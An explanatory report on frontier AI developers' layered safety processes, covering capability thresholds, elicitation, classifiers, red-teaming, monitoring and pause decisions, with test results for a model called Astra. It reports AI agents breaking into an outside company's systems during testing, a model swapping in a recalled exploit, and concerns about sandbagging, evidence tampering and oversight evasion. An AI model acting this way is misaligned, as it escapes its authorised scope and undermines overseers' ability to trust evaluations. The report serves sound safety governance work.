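# Layered safety processes for frontier AI models: testing before release, automated monitoring and decisions to pause

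## The layers of a frontier safety process and the terms it uses

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both build such models. The models write software, work through scientific problems and increasingly act on their own through tools such as a web browser or a command line. Some of these abilities could help a person, or the model itself, cause damage on a very large scale. Developers therefore use several safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance of harm from a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its output or limiting who may use it. Developers also test the model before release, monitor it afterwards and give named people the authority to stop or change it. A safety framework is a developer's published policy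 on which dangers it tests for, what protections it requires and who decides.

The frameworks cover a short list of extreme harms and leave most complaints about chatbots to other policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three abilities that could lead to such harm: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up AI research. It includes self-improvement because accelerated research could create new dangers faster than the company's staff can find and manage them.

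Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons in the hands of people with basic technical training and one for new weapons in the hands of well-funded teams. The third concerns automated research. The fourth concerns AI systems that an organisation trusts so widely, and gives so much access, that they could plausibly commit sabotage that later leads to catastrophe. This list differs from OpenAI's. Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, and OpenAI treats unauthorised action by a model mainly as a way the harms it tracks could come about. OpenAI also removed persuasion from its framework in 2025, saying it did not fit the criteria.

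### Misuse and misalignment

Misuse is harm that a person causes by using a model. Misalignment is a model pursuing aims or taking actions that its developer or user did not intend or authorise. The two need different remedies. A developer can refuse a malicious customer or close their account, but neither helps when everyone involved means well and the model still does something harmful.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was running AI agents (models that carry out tasks through tools) on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had not released the model responsible. A check at the point of release would have come too late. In *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes the preparations for releasing a model with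 exceptional hacking ability, OpenAI accordingly applies protections against misalignment to internal development as well as to public use.

People often mention "loss of control" alongside misalignment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the phrase for risks that arise when people cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Misalignment is one possible cause of loss of control, though a misaligned action can also be small and easy to reverse.

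### One model from start to finish

Suppose a developer is about to train a model called Heron. Before training begins, its staff write down capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger protection or a halt. One might be the ability to help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. This threshold is based on a threat model, an account of who might use Heron to cause harm, how they might do it, and what obstacles they currently face. The staff also decide which protections each threshold requires. They do this early because once Heron is finished and customers are waiting, everyone at the company has a motive to interpret an ambiguous test result favorably.

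Testing starts during training, with automated tests first because they are easy to repeat. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score that the developer treats as a sign, but not proof, that Heron may have reached a capability threshold. A low score can mislead, since a model may do badly at a task without good prompts or the right tools. Much of the testers' work is therefore elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or further training to draw out a model's full ability. They often test a helpful-only model, a version of Heron without refusal training, to measure what Heron could do if its refusals failed. Even so, OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what users may later get out of a model.

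If the scores look worrying, slower testing follows. Biologists or security engineers probe Heron by hand, and outside organisations, which have less at stake in a good result, run their own tests. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes how to rule out a danger. Testers look for tasks that any model with the dangerous ability could almost certainly do, then try to show that Heron fails at them even after a serious effort to make it succeed. This method works only while models still fail at some relevant task.

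Suppose Heron crosses its biology threshold. Engineers train it to refuse requests for help with weapons and add classifiers, programs that sort content into categories, in this case harmful and harmless. Most of them check the text that goes into and comes out of the model, but an activation classifier checks the model's internal activity. Staff and hired outsiders then attack these safeguards. This is called red-teaming. They look for jailbreaks, inputs that get Heron to give help it was trained to refuse. The most serious find is a universal jailbreak, which works across many requests, so an attacker doesn't have to find a new jailbreak for each one.

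A classifier's recall is the share of dangerous cases it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags. If 100 of a million requests to Heron are dangerous, a classifier with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate catches 95 of them, misses 5, and flags about 10,000 harmless requests. Engineers can set the classifier to flag requests more readily so that it misses fewer dangerous ones, but it will then interrupt more harmless requests too.

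At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group then reviews reports on the model's abilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. Decision-makers at both companies have to judge the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after accounting for safeguards. The most demanding way for staff to present the evidence is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power already rely on safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, treats them as a goal and says that AI does not yet allow the same rigour.

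Besides answering yes or no, the decision-makers can ask for more tests, release Heron to a few vetted users, or pause. A pause can apply to training or to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week stop to reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the company's latest models. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports Anthropic's November 2026 pause on the general release of new advanced models.

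Heron's first users are probably the developer's own staff. A developer's use of its own model, often before any public release, is called internal deployment, and monitoring has to begin by this stage. Automated monitors check what people ask and what Heron does. They may also read its chain of thought, the reasoning text a model produces before it answers or acts, which may reveal a plan to get round a restriction before Heron carries it out. Detectors that need little compute screen everything and pass suspicious cases to stronger detectors, and people handle the most serious alerts.

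The developer may still have to reassess Heron later. Someone may publish a new jailbreak, or the developer may let customers train the model further on their own data, which can undo its refusals. OpenAI requires a new assessment when it changes how it offers a model and the old reports no longer reasonably apply as a result. It also requires a review of the safeguards when evidence suggests they are failing. METR's template adds full tests at least every six months, because users keep finding ways to get more out of a model even when the model hasn't changed.

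### Which safeguard addresses what

| Layer | What it does | Aimed at |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The model declines harmful requests | Misuse |
| Access limits | Only vetted users get the riskiest functions | Misuse |
| Classifiers on requests and answers | Block harmful content | Misuse |
| Protection of the model's weights | Keeps thieves from copying the model | Mainly misuse |
| Alignment training | Makes unauthorised actions less likely | Misalignment |
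| Isolation and restricted permissions | Limit what the model can reach | Mainly misalignment |
| Capability tests | Show how much harm is possible | Both |
| Monitoring | Catches harmful use or unauthorised action in progress | Both |
| The power to withhold or pause | Stops training, use or release | Both |

The sorting is rough in places. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can remove its refusals and run it without the developer's filters. Monitoring involves two jobs, checking requests and accounts for signs of a malicious customer and checking a model's reasoning and actions for signs of misalignment.

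Misalignment also poses a problem that misuse does not, because a misaligned model might corrupt the evidence on which the safety process relies. OpenAI uses "sandbagging" to describe a model behaving significantly differently in tests than under real conditions. In that case, it would either find an elicitation method that overcomes the difference or assume a cautious upper bound on what the model can do. Once AI systems carry out much of the research behind a risk assessment, Anthropic wants analysts to consider that those systems may have manipulated key evidence.

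### Why developers stack safeguards

No single safeguard catches everything. OpenAI reports that Astra, its model with exceptional hacking ability, refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own set of jailbreak attempts, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT‑5.6 Sol. That still leaves 8.5% for other safeguards to catch. OpenAI backs up the refusals with classifiers, and the classifiers with a slower search for abuse that has already got through. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* calls this principle defence in depth and describes it as "safety through redundancy".

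The layers differ partly because they work under different constraints. Anthropic (2026) keeps an October 2024 plan on its policy page with four layers, each meant to catch misuse that got past the one before. The first layer is access controls. The second is a set of classifiers that check requests and answers in real time, which must be fast because customers are waiting. The third is a set of classifiers that run afterwards, so they can use much more computation and may well catch requests that the real-time classifiers missed. In one version of the plan, a small model scans everything and passes anything suspicious to a larger one. The fourth layer looks for jailbreaks that have already succeeded, so that staff can retrain the classifiers against them.

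How much layering helps depends on whether the layers miss different things. A disguise that gets past one classifier may also get past a second trained on the same examples, in which case two layers protect little better than one. A layer also protects only where the developer uses it. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2026 that its monitoring of models in training and internal use had focused on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. Extra layers can also hinder users, and OpenAI warned that Astra's would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including that of people defending computer systems.

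### Where the frameworks came from

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined levels of capability and the protections each would require, which it called AI Safety Levels. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

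While preparing an international summit on AI safety, the British government asked leading developers to publish their policies beforehand. On 27 October 2023 it published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (UK government, 2023), which lists nine practices that companies had adopted or researchers had proposed. Many leading companies had already committed to six of them that July. The first practice, "responsible capability scaling", covers most of Heron's story. Developers set thresholds in advance, attach protections to them, assess the residual risk and prepare to pause if the protections are not ready. The government stressed that it was not mandating any of these practices. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December (OpenAI, 2025).

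The largest change since then came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its policy. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard alone. Its reason is that if one careful developer stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

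Companies' safety frameworks are still changing in late 2026. The newest version of Anthropic's policy listed on 2 December was 3.4 (Anthropic, 2026), and Axios reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework. Lawmakers have made some elements of these frameworks compulsory. According to GovAI, the frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

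## Setting the capability thresholds that trigger action

To write a capability threshold for Heron, the developer's staff look in their threat model for the bottleneck, the obstacle that stops most attackers today. A model that could remove this obstacle would raise the risk, so the staff use a description of that ability as the threshold.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with Astra, sets out this reasoning for biology. OpenAI hypothesizes that novices trying to make a known pathogen mostly lack laboratory skill, particularly tacit knowledge (know-how learned by doing and rarely written down) and the ability to work out why an experiment failed. It therefore tests whether a model can help with both. For experts trying to create a new pathogen, OpenAI expects the obstacles to include having the idea and designing the organism, so it tests biological design.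 OpenAI also wrote three detailed scenarios, each with a different pathogen and attacker, which it shows to selected outside reviewers but does not publish. It is preparing four more for the expert case, and held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders to identify the bottlenecks.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* instead starts with the catastrophes Meta wants to prevent, then works back to the events that could cause each one and the abilities a model would need to contribute. Meta chose this order because the catastrophes worth preventing change less from year to year than models' abilities do.

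The line between safe and dangerous ability is an estimate. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes the harm estimates behind its weapons scenarios as highly uncertain, because historical data are scarce. The laboratory based them on published research, case studies, expert surveys and its own staff's judgement, and uses them mainly to decide which scenarios to prioritise.

Developers set thresholds for only some dangers. OpenAI tracks an ability only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, if tests can measure it, if the harm would be new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and if the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Meta's criteria are almost the same but don't require that the ability be measurable. Under OpenAI's requirement, a grave danger can go without a threshold because nobody knows how to test for it. OpenAI keeps a second list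 of abilities that it studies but does not track, including help with nuclear weapons and a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown.

A threshold for "meaningful help" also needs a baseline to measure that help against. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline matters because a developer that compared each model with the previous one might find only a small increase every time, even if the total increase had become large.

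### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework had four levels, from Low to Critical. In April 2025, OpenAI reduced them to two, High and Critical. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while Critical capability could create unprecedented ones.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, connected to equipment, completes the whole production of a biological threat without human help |
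| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Meets either of the two conditions set out below |
| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

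OpenAI must put stronger security around a model that reaches the High level in any category. If the category is biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model. For cybersecurity, it must have safeguards against misalignment as well before large-scale internal deployment, because a model that can hack might break out of the systems OpenAI uses to contain and monitor it.

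A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of these conditions:

- It can find flaws and build working zero-day exploits, of every level of severity, in many hardened critical systems in the real world, with no human intervening. A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, and a hardened system is one with extra protection against attack.
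- Given only a broad goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish.

These conditions are more concrete than most, but they still need interpreting. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and in September it concluded that Astra qualified. OpenAI's own experts had watched the model break into a hardened browser and operating system, but Irregular, an outside security company, saw no successful attack on fully hardened targets. The definition does not specify how many systems count as "many" or how hardened a target has to be, and OpenAI interpreted it cautiously.

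For Critical models, the 2025 framework only instructs OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified them. This gap became a practical problem with Astra because the framework set a condition for stopping development but no standard for resuming it, and OpenAI had to develop its protections when the model already existed. Axios notes that most of the framework, which OpenAI is now rewriting, dates back to 2023.

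*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, defends the Low and Medium levels that OpenAI dropped. It concedes that they triggered little, since every decent model would be at least Medium by then, but argues that they gave people a scale for comparing models and for asking how dangerous a Medium model already was. With only High and Critical, the public learns less about a model that is approaching a threshold.

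### Anthropic's thresholds for ability and for use

Anthropic's version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, has a threshold for known chemical and biological weapons that resembles OpenAI's High level. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain, and then use, such a weapon capable of catastrophic damage.

The threshold for novel weapons is based on a different constraint, the scarcity of top experts. Anthropic estimates that there are perhaps a few hundred relevant world-leading specialists. A model crosses the threshold if a well-funded team could use it instead of recruiting one of these specialists, for all the work from designing the agent to spreading it. Anthropic assumes a team with millions of dollars and recent graduates of leading doctoral programmes, and a weapon that could do at least as much harm as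 COVID-19. It revised this threshold in May 2026 to fit the threat more closely.

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings depends partly on how people use the model. To meet it, an AI must have wide trust and access, as well as a moderate capacity to pursue goals on its own and to deceive. A developer could therefore cross the threshold by giving an existing model more work and permissions, without training a new one. Anthropic thinks the near-term danger lies mostly inside AI companies, where a model might tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

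The last threshold concerns automated research in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI. For now, Anthropic tests only for the automation of AI research, because that work suits current models and is easier to assess, and because faster AI progress could bring on all the other dangers in quick succession.

### Google DeepMind's early warnings and Meta's three levels

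Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its main thresholds critical capability levels. Each describes the minimum capability a model would need to open a path to severe harm. The misuse levels cover cyberattack, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The weapons level applies when a model gives attackers with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale in the company's reference scenarios. The manipulation level applies when a model could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Google DeepMind labels the manipulation level exploratory, and OpenAI removed this area from its own framework in April 2025.

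In April 2026 Google DeepMind added tracked capability levels, which apply to significant harm that falls short of severe. The aim is to spot less extreme risks sooner, according to an update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). OpenAI, by contrast, had dropped its lower levels. One tracked level covers weapons, and another covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to get round basic oversight and to discover and use details of the setting it is running in. A model reaches the stealth and situational awareness level when the company can no longer rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. Google DeepMind then reassesses the risk periodically, including the risk from its own staff's use of the model.

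Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds slightly below its critical levels, to identify models that may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the alert threshold for cybersecurity but did not reach the critical level, according to the company's model card as reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. By October 2026 the company was reporting on both kinds of level, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) separately assesses the critical and tracked levels for weapons.

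When a model triggers an alert, Google DeepMind normally prepares protections. It may also move the alert threshold if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This is sensible when the original threshold was too low, but it means an alert commits the company to little more than reassessing the risk.

Meta sorts models into three levels by how much they could contribute to its threat scenarios before any safeguards. A Moderate model could not contribute substantially to any of them. A High model could do so once released, and Meta must bring the risk down to Moderate before release. A model is Critical if merely continuing to develop it could contribute substantially, or if releasing it would uniquely enable one of the scenarios and no safeguard would work in the planned setting. Meta continues developing a Critical model only if the catastrophic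 risks are within acceptable levels. Oddly, the Critical rating can depend on whether safeguards would work, even though the levels are meant to rate risk before safeguards, so two companies could rate the same model differently because one had better defences.

One of Meta's cyber scenarios has a usable yardstick in the time human experts would need. It covers automated discovery and exploitation of flaws in popular software, done much faster or at much lower cost than by teams of human experts, who would need a month or more to find the same flaws. Meta's thresholds for loss of control concern the failure of two controls, the company's ability to evaluate a model before deployment and its ability to monitor the model in operation. Meta does not try to list the eventual harms from loss of control, many of which it considers unforeseeable.

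### Deciding when AI has automated AI research

All four companies try to define the point at which AI takes over AI research or greatly speeds it up, but they use quite different measures.

| Company | Automation of the work | Speed of progress |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Critical) | A superhuman research scientist | A model generation in a fifth of the 2024 time, sustained for months |
| Anthropic | Replaces all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost | Twice the previous rate, plausibly because of automation |
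| Google DeepMind | Replaces any of Google's teams working on AI capabilities at about the same cost | Substantial acceleration over historical rates through use of the model |
| Meta | Reliably does tasks typical of an AI researcher | New abilities appear faster than the company can evaluate them |

Anthropic's definition is the most detailed, and a model needs to satisfy only one of its two parts. A model meets the substitution test if models could do the work of the company's entire research and engineering staff at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. If the staff cost $1 billion a year, models that did all of their work for up to $5 billion a year would pass.

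The speed test is whether the rate of AI progress has doubled. Suppose that in an ordinary year, developers train with 3 times as much computing power as the year before, and better algorithms get 3 times as much out of each unit of it. Anthropic multiplies these to get a 9-fold "effective scaleup". At double the rate, two ordinary years of progress happen in one, so the yearly scaleup becomes 9 × 9 = 81-fold rather than 18-fold. In general, a yearly factor of *g* becomes *g*².

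Anthropic warns that doubling the overall pace of AI progress is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity. By its figures, if AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress alone, the yearly gain from algorithms would rise from 3-fold to 9-fold. With computing power still growing 3-fold, the total gain would be 27-fold, which is only one and a half times the normal pace. Doubling the overall pace would take an 81-fold gain. If computing power grew no faster than usual, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold in a year to reach that, three times their usual pace.

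To meet the test, the new rate must be twice what Anthropic would have expected and twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must also plausibly have caused much of the increase, and the trend must look likely to lead to further acceleration.

Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July. It described the April revision as mostly clarification, with some substantive changes to match its original meaning. The July revision addressed a hypothetical case in which AI tools make research much faster, but chips become scarce and the easy ideas run out, so overall progress holds steady or even slows. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, even though progress would have been far slower without the tools, because the two effects might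 continue to cancel out. It wants to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, and it acknowledges that it has been hard to find a workable definition for this.

The July wording has a practical advantage because a company can at least try to measure whether its overall progress has doubled, whereas nobody can observe how fast research would have gone without AI. But AI could do a very large share of the research without meeting the speed test if the overall pace were unremarkable. Anthropic would then depend on the substitution test, which a model does not meet if people still do some essential part of the work.

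When judging how much its models can speed up AI research, Google DeepMind counts its own experience of using them as evidence, because no outsider is likely to work harder at getting that speedup. The company would not trust the same kind of evidence for weapons. An outsider may work harder than the company to get dangerous help with biology from a model, so the company's own tests may understate the risk.

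### Turning a description into a score

OpenAI attaches an indicative threshold to each of its biology tests because testers cannot tell from a phrase such as "meaningful help to novices" which score should cause concern. For troubleshooting tests, it usually gives human experts the same questions and sets the threshold at the 80th percentile of their scores. On one set of virology questions, 36 experts averaged 22.1% and the 78th percentile was 30.8%, which OpenAI rounded to 31% and used as its estimate of the 80th percentile.

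No comparable human scores exist for predicting how a mutation changes a protein. For its newest tests of biological design, OpenAI surveyed outside experts and combined their answers with internal discussion.

| Test | Source of the indicative threshold | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 36 virology experts, about the 80th percentile | 31% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 19 scientists with PhDs, 80th percentile | 54% |
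| Errors in unpublished protocols | 12 experts with PhDs, 80th percentile | 36.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | The experts' most common answer to each question | 80% |
| Effect of mutations on a human protein | Survey of 14 experts and internal discussion | 0.60 (a perfect prediction scores 1) |
| Entry of bat coronaviruses into cells | Survey of 14 experts and internal discussion | 0.75 on a combined score |

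Scores like these let OpenAI compare models with one another and with people, and anyone who reads the report can see whether a model is above or below a threshold. But the thresholds are less precise than their decimal places make them look. With twelve experts, the 80th percentile depends on roughly the third- and fourth-best scores, so recruiting two different people could move it noticeably. The surveys gather opinions about which score would be worrying, and OpenAI calls the results preliminary and says that setting thresholds is difficult.

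There is a larger gap between the test and the danger. The capability threshold for known weapons concerns what a novice could do with a model's help, while the test compares the model's written answers with those of experts. A model might correctly diagnose a failed experiment for someone who lacks the laboratory skills to act on the advice. OpenAI accepts this, and after Astra passed three of the four indicative thresholds for High, the company described the High rating as a precaution and said that studies of people working in real laboratories might change it. The design tests are even further from an attack. One uses viruses that infect only bacteria, and OpenAI chose it because anticipating how a virus will evolve takes biological understanding that could also help someone design a pathogen.

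### Listed safeguards or a strong argument

The companies also disagree about how much to decide in advance. In one approach, a developer writes down each threshold together with the safeguards it will require. Outsiders can check the list, engineers know what to build, and an executive with a product to launch has less room to settle for weaker protection. Anthropic's early policies took this approach, with specific controls for each AI Safety Level.

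Lists and thresholds written early can turn out to be wrong, and Anthropic has revised its own policy in several ways. The first version treated a model's ability to copy itself and adapt as a trigger for stronger protection. In October 2024 Anthropic concluded that the level of ability it had originally considered did not justify that protection, and made it a trigger for further testing instead. It also dropped a fixed 6-fold safety buffer between current models and dangerous ones, because the science of testing could not support a precise figure. It stopped using tests chosen in advance, which might miss new risks or trigger action too soon, and required its staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough from the threshold.

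The 2026 policy extends this approach to safeguards. When models cross a threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that the danger is contained. For novel weapons, a developer would argue that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its products or stealing the model. Anthropic suggests this would probably require, among other things, security strong enough that even well-resourced groups would be unlikely to steal the model. It leaves the method open because a specific list for future models proved too rigid.

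Anthropic acknowledges that this approach has a weakness, which is that developers may disagree about what counts as a good assessment of risk. An auditor can establish that a control is missing, but the strength of an argument is a matter of opinion, and the company making the argument has an interest in finding it strong. Anthropic would prefer independent bodies to decide which developers must make such arguments and which arguments are good enough. It hopes for national regulation eventually, and for voluntary review by auditors or standards organisations before then.

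In practice, all four frameworks mix the two approaches. Anthropic's policy still lists safeguards for known chemical and biological weapons, where the company already has protections running: classifiers at least as robust as its first generation, access controls, red-teaming, payments to outsiders who find jailbreaks, and security measures. Google DeepMind recommends a set level of security for each critical capability and also requires a safety case. OpenAI's requirements look more like a checklist, but its leaders still have to judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

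A list is most useful for a danger that developers have already faced, because they have some experience of what works, and least useful for abilities that no model has yet shown. OpenAI, for example, had not written its Critical standard. An argument can cover such abilities, provided someone other than its author has the authority to reject it.

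## Testing a model's dangerous capabilities before release

Once Heron's developer has written down its thresholds, its staff have to find out whether Heron crosses them. The most serious testing errors are those that make a model look weaker than it is, because a weak result allows its release.

### When to test

Testing a model only just before release may leave no time to build safeguards. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written as if by an imaginary developer, therefore includes lighter tests throughout development. The developer might run these at every doubling of "effective compute", after each later phase of training, and before it gives the model new tools, gives new teams access to it or has it run important internal operations. The developer does a full assessment before release, and again whenever the model or its use changes materially.

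Anthropic used to schedule its testing partly by effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. Under its May 2025 policy, a new round of comprehensive testing was due when a model reached four times the effective compute of the last model tested that way, or when six months of improvements in fine-tuning, prompting and similar techniques had built up. The company counted those improvements in months because it had no way to measure their effect. It had originally set the interval at three months, but that pushed staff to test often when they could have been improving the tests.

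The 2026 policy has no such number. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and the riskiest internal ones. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model it has already analysed. It also publishes one within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

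Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 illustrates the newer approach. The company judged that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed, and used the earlier assessment as its reference point. This saves work but relies heavily on how staff judge "more capable". METR's template allows a similar shortcut on stricter terms. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant tests, and the developer must know of no other change that could materially raise the risk.

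After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI also moved some testing earlier by requiring Astra models to pass alignment tests before its staff could use them widely as coding agents.

### Which version to test, and how hard to push it

Because an attacker may get past a model's refusals, Anthropic's 2025 policy required tests on models without safety training. METR likewise recommends using helpful-only models for any test on which the ordinary model refuses some tasks.

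A helpful-only model can score lower than the ordinary version of the same model. On OpenAI's test of predicting how mutations change a human protein, the helpful-only Astra scored 0.35 and the ordinary version 0.40. On the test with bat coronaviruses, the helpful-only model scored slightly higher, at 0.45 compared with 0.42. A developer that wants to know the most its model can do should test both versions and use the better score, as OpenAI did on the protein test.

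Testers then try to raise the model's score. Anthropic's policy once set this effort at 1% of compute, but in October 2024 the company replaced that figure with a general requirement to match the effort it expected from real adversaries. METR recommends training the model to use tools well and trying different scaffolds, the software that lets a model plan and work over many steps. It also recommends letting agents run until performance levels off or the cost reaches what a skilled person would charge for the same task. The cost limit is sensible because an attacker gains little from a model that costs more than a person.

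METR also lists facts that a developer should give its testers. One is whether anyone spent at least a full working week drawing out the model's ability on complex tasks. Another is whether a competent outsider with simple tools could match the developer's best results. If an outsider could not, testers with only simple tools will underestimate the model.

Reading the transcripts matters as much as trying harder to draw out a model's abilities, because a model may fail when the task itself is broken. OpenAI stopped relying on one test of research ability partly because some of its problems could not be solved under the test conditions. Faulty grading can also lower scores. On SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding flaws in browser software, OpenAI found that the public grading program could not reliably identify which flaw a model had found. This capped scores, so the company had another AI agent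 check the work.

Techniques for eliciting a model's capabilities keep improving, so Anthropic's 2025 policy had staff informally forecast how much better the same model might do by the next round of tests. Anthropic called the underlying questions open research problems.

### Scoring Astra's biology tests

OpenAI ran four biology tests for its High threshold on a version of Astra that still refused some questions. It therefore scored each test in two ways. The first score counts only correct answers, while the refusal-adjusted score also counts refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as successes.

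| Test | Questions | Correct answers only | Refusal-adjusted | Indicative threshold | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 55.78% | 63.11% | 31% | Above on both scores |
| Errors in published protocols | 108 | 41.36% | 45.37% | 54% | Below on both scores |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 63.33% | 90.00% | 80% | Above only when adjusted |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 156 | 48.44% | 63.46% | 36.4% | Above on both scores |

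The adjustment changes the finding on only one test, tacit knowledge, which has 60 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Astra scored 63.33%, or 38 correct answers, ten short of the 48 it needed. But it refused or only partly answered another 16, and counting those as successes raises the total to 54, or 90%.

Testers can't tell from a refusal whether the model knew the answer, so the two scores are the lowest and highest possible results. The upper score is almost certainly too high, because Astra would probably have got some of the 16 refused questions wrong. A middle estimate leaves out the refused questions, as SecureBio, one of OpenAI's outside testers, does. Astra got 38 of the 44 questions it answered right, or 86%, which is above the 80% threshold. To stay below the threshold on all 60 questions, it would have had to miss at least seven of the 16 it refused. That could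 happen if it mostly refused the hardest questions, but testers couldn't rule out a pass on this evidence.

Refusal-adjusted scores are harder to compare across models. If a new model refuses more often, its adjusted score can rise without any gain in knowledge. OpenAI attributed most of Astra's large jumps on some tests to this effect.

OpenAI gave Astra a precautionary High rating because it passed three of four tests, although the evidence that it had become more dangerous was fairly weak. Earlier models had also passed the tacit-knowledge test, and OpenAI thinks that this test and the one on unpublished protocols may have become too easy to be informative. But to rate Astra below High, the company would have needed evidence that the model lacked something a novice needs, and the three tests it passed could not provide that. Its low score on the fourth test, which covered published protocols,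 was not enough, since a novice could still get help with the rest. Rating a dangerous model too low is also the worse mistake, because it could help someone make a weapon, whereas if OpenAI rates a harmless model High, it pays for extra safeguards and annoys some biologists.

Astra scored below the cutoff on all four tests for the Critical threshold in biology. It came closest when predicting how well variants of a virus shell would package, scoring 0.528 against a cutoff of 0.600. The earlier model, GPT‑5.6 Sol, had scored 0.529, so OpenAI saw no progress on that test.

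### The evidence on hacking

OpenAI began its cybersecurity testing with public benchmarks. One of these, ExploitBench, contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model gets five attempts at each flaw. It earns credit for partial progress and full marks if it manages to run code of its choice in any attempt. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried.

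OpenAI doubted its result because the flaws were public and Astra might have read about them in training. This problem, in which a model has already seen a test's answers, is called contamination. In one clear case, a transcript showed that Astra failed to exploit the flaw in the task, recalled a different published flaw, and used that one to reach the goal. This took real skill, but the benchmark was supposed to measure whether Astra could exploit the flaw it was given. ExploitGym guards against such substitutions by having an AI judge confirm that the model used the intended flaw. Anthropic also reports ExploitBench scores for its models, so contamination could inflate results at more than one company.

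To check whether Astra was relying on recall, OpenAI built a test set of 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded far more often than GPT‑5.6 Sol and needed much less text. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had yet reported. These two are the best evidence that recall does not explain Astra's ability, because it could not have memorised them.

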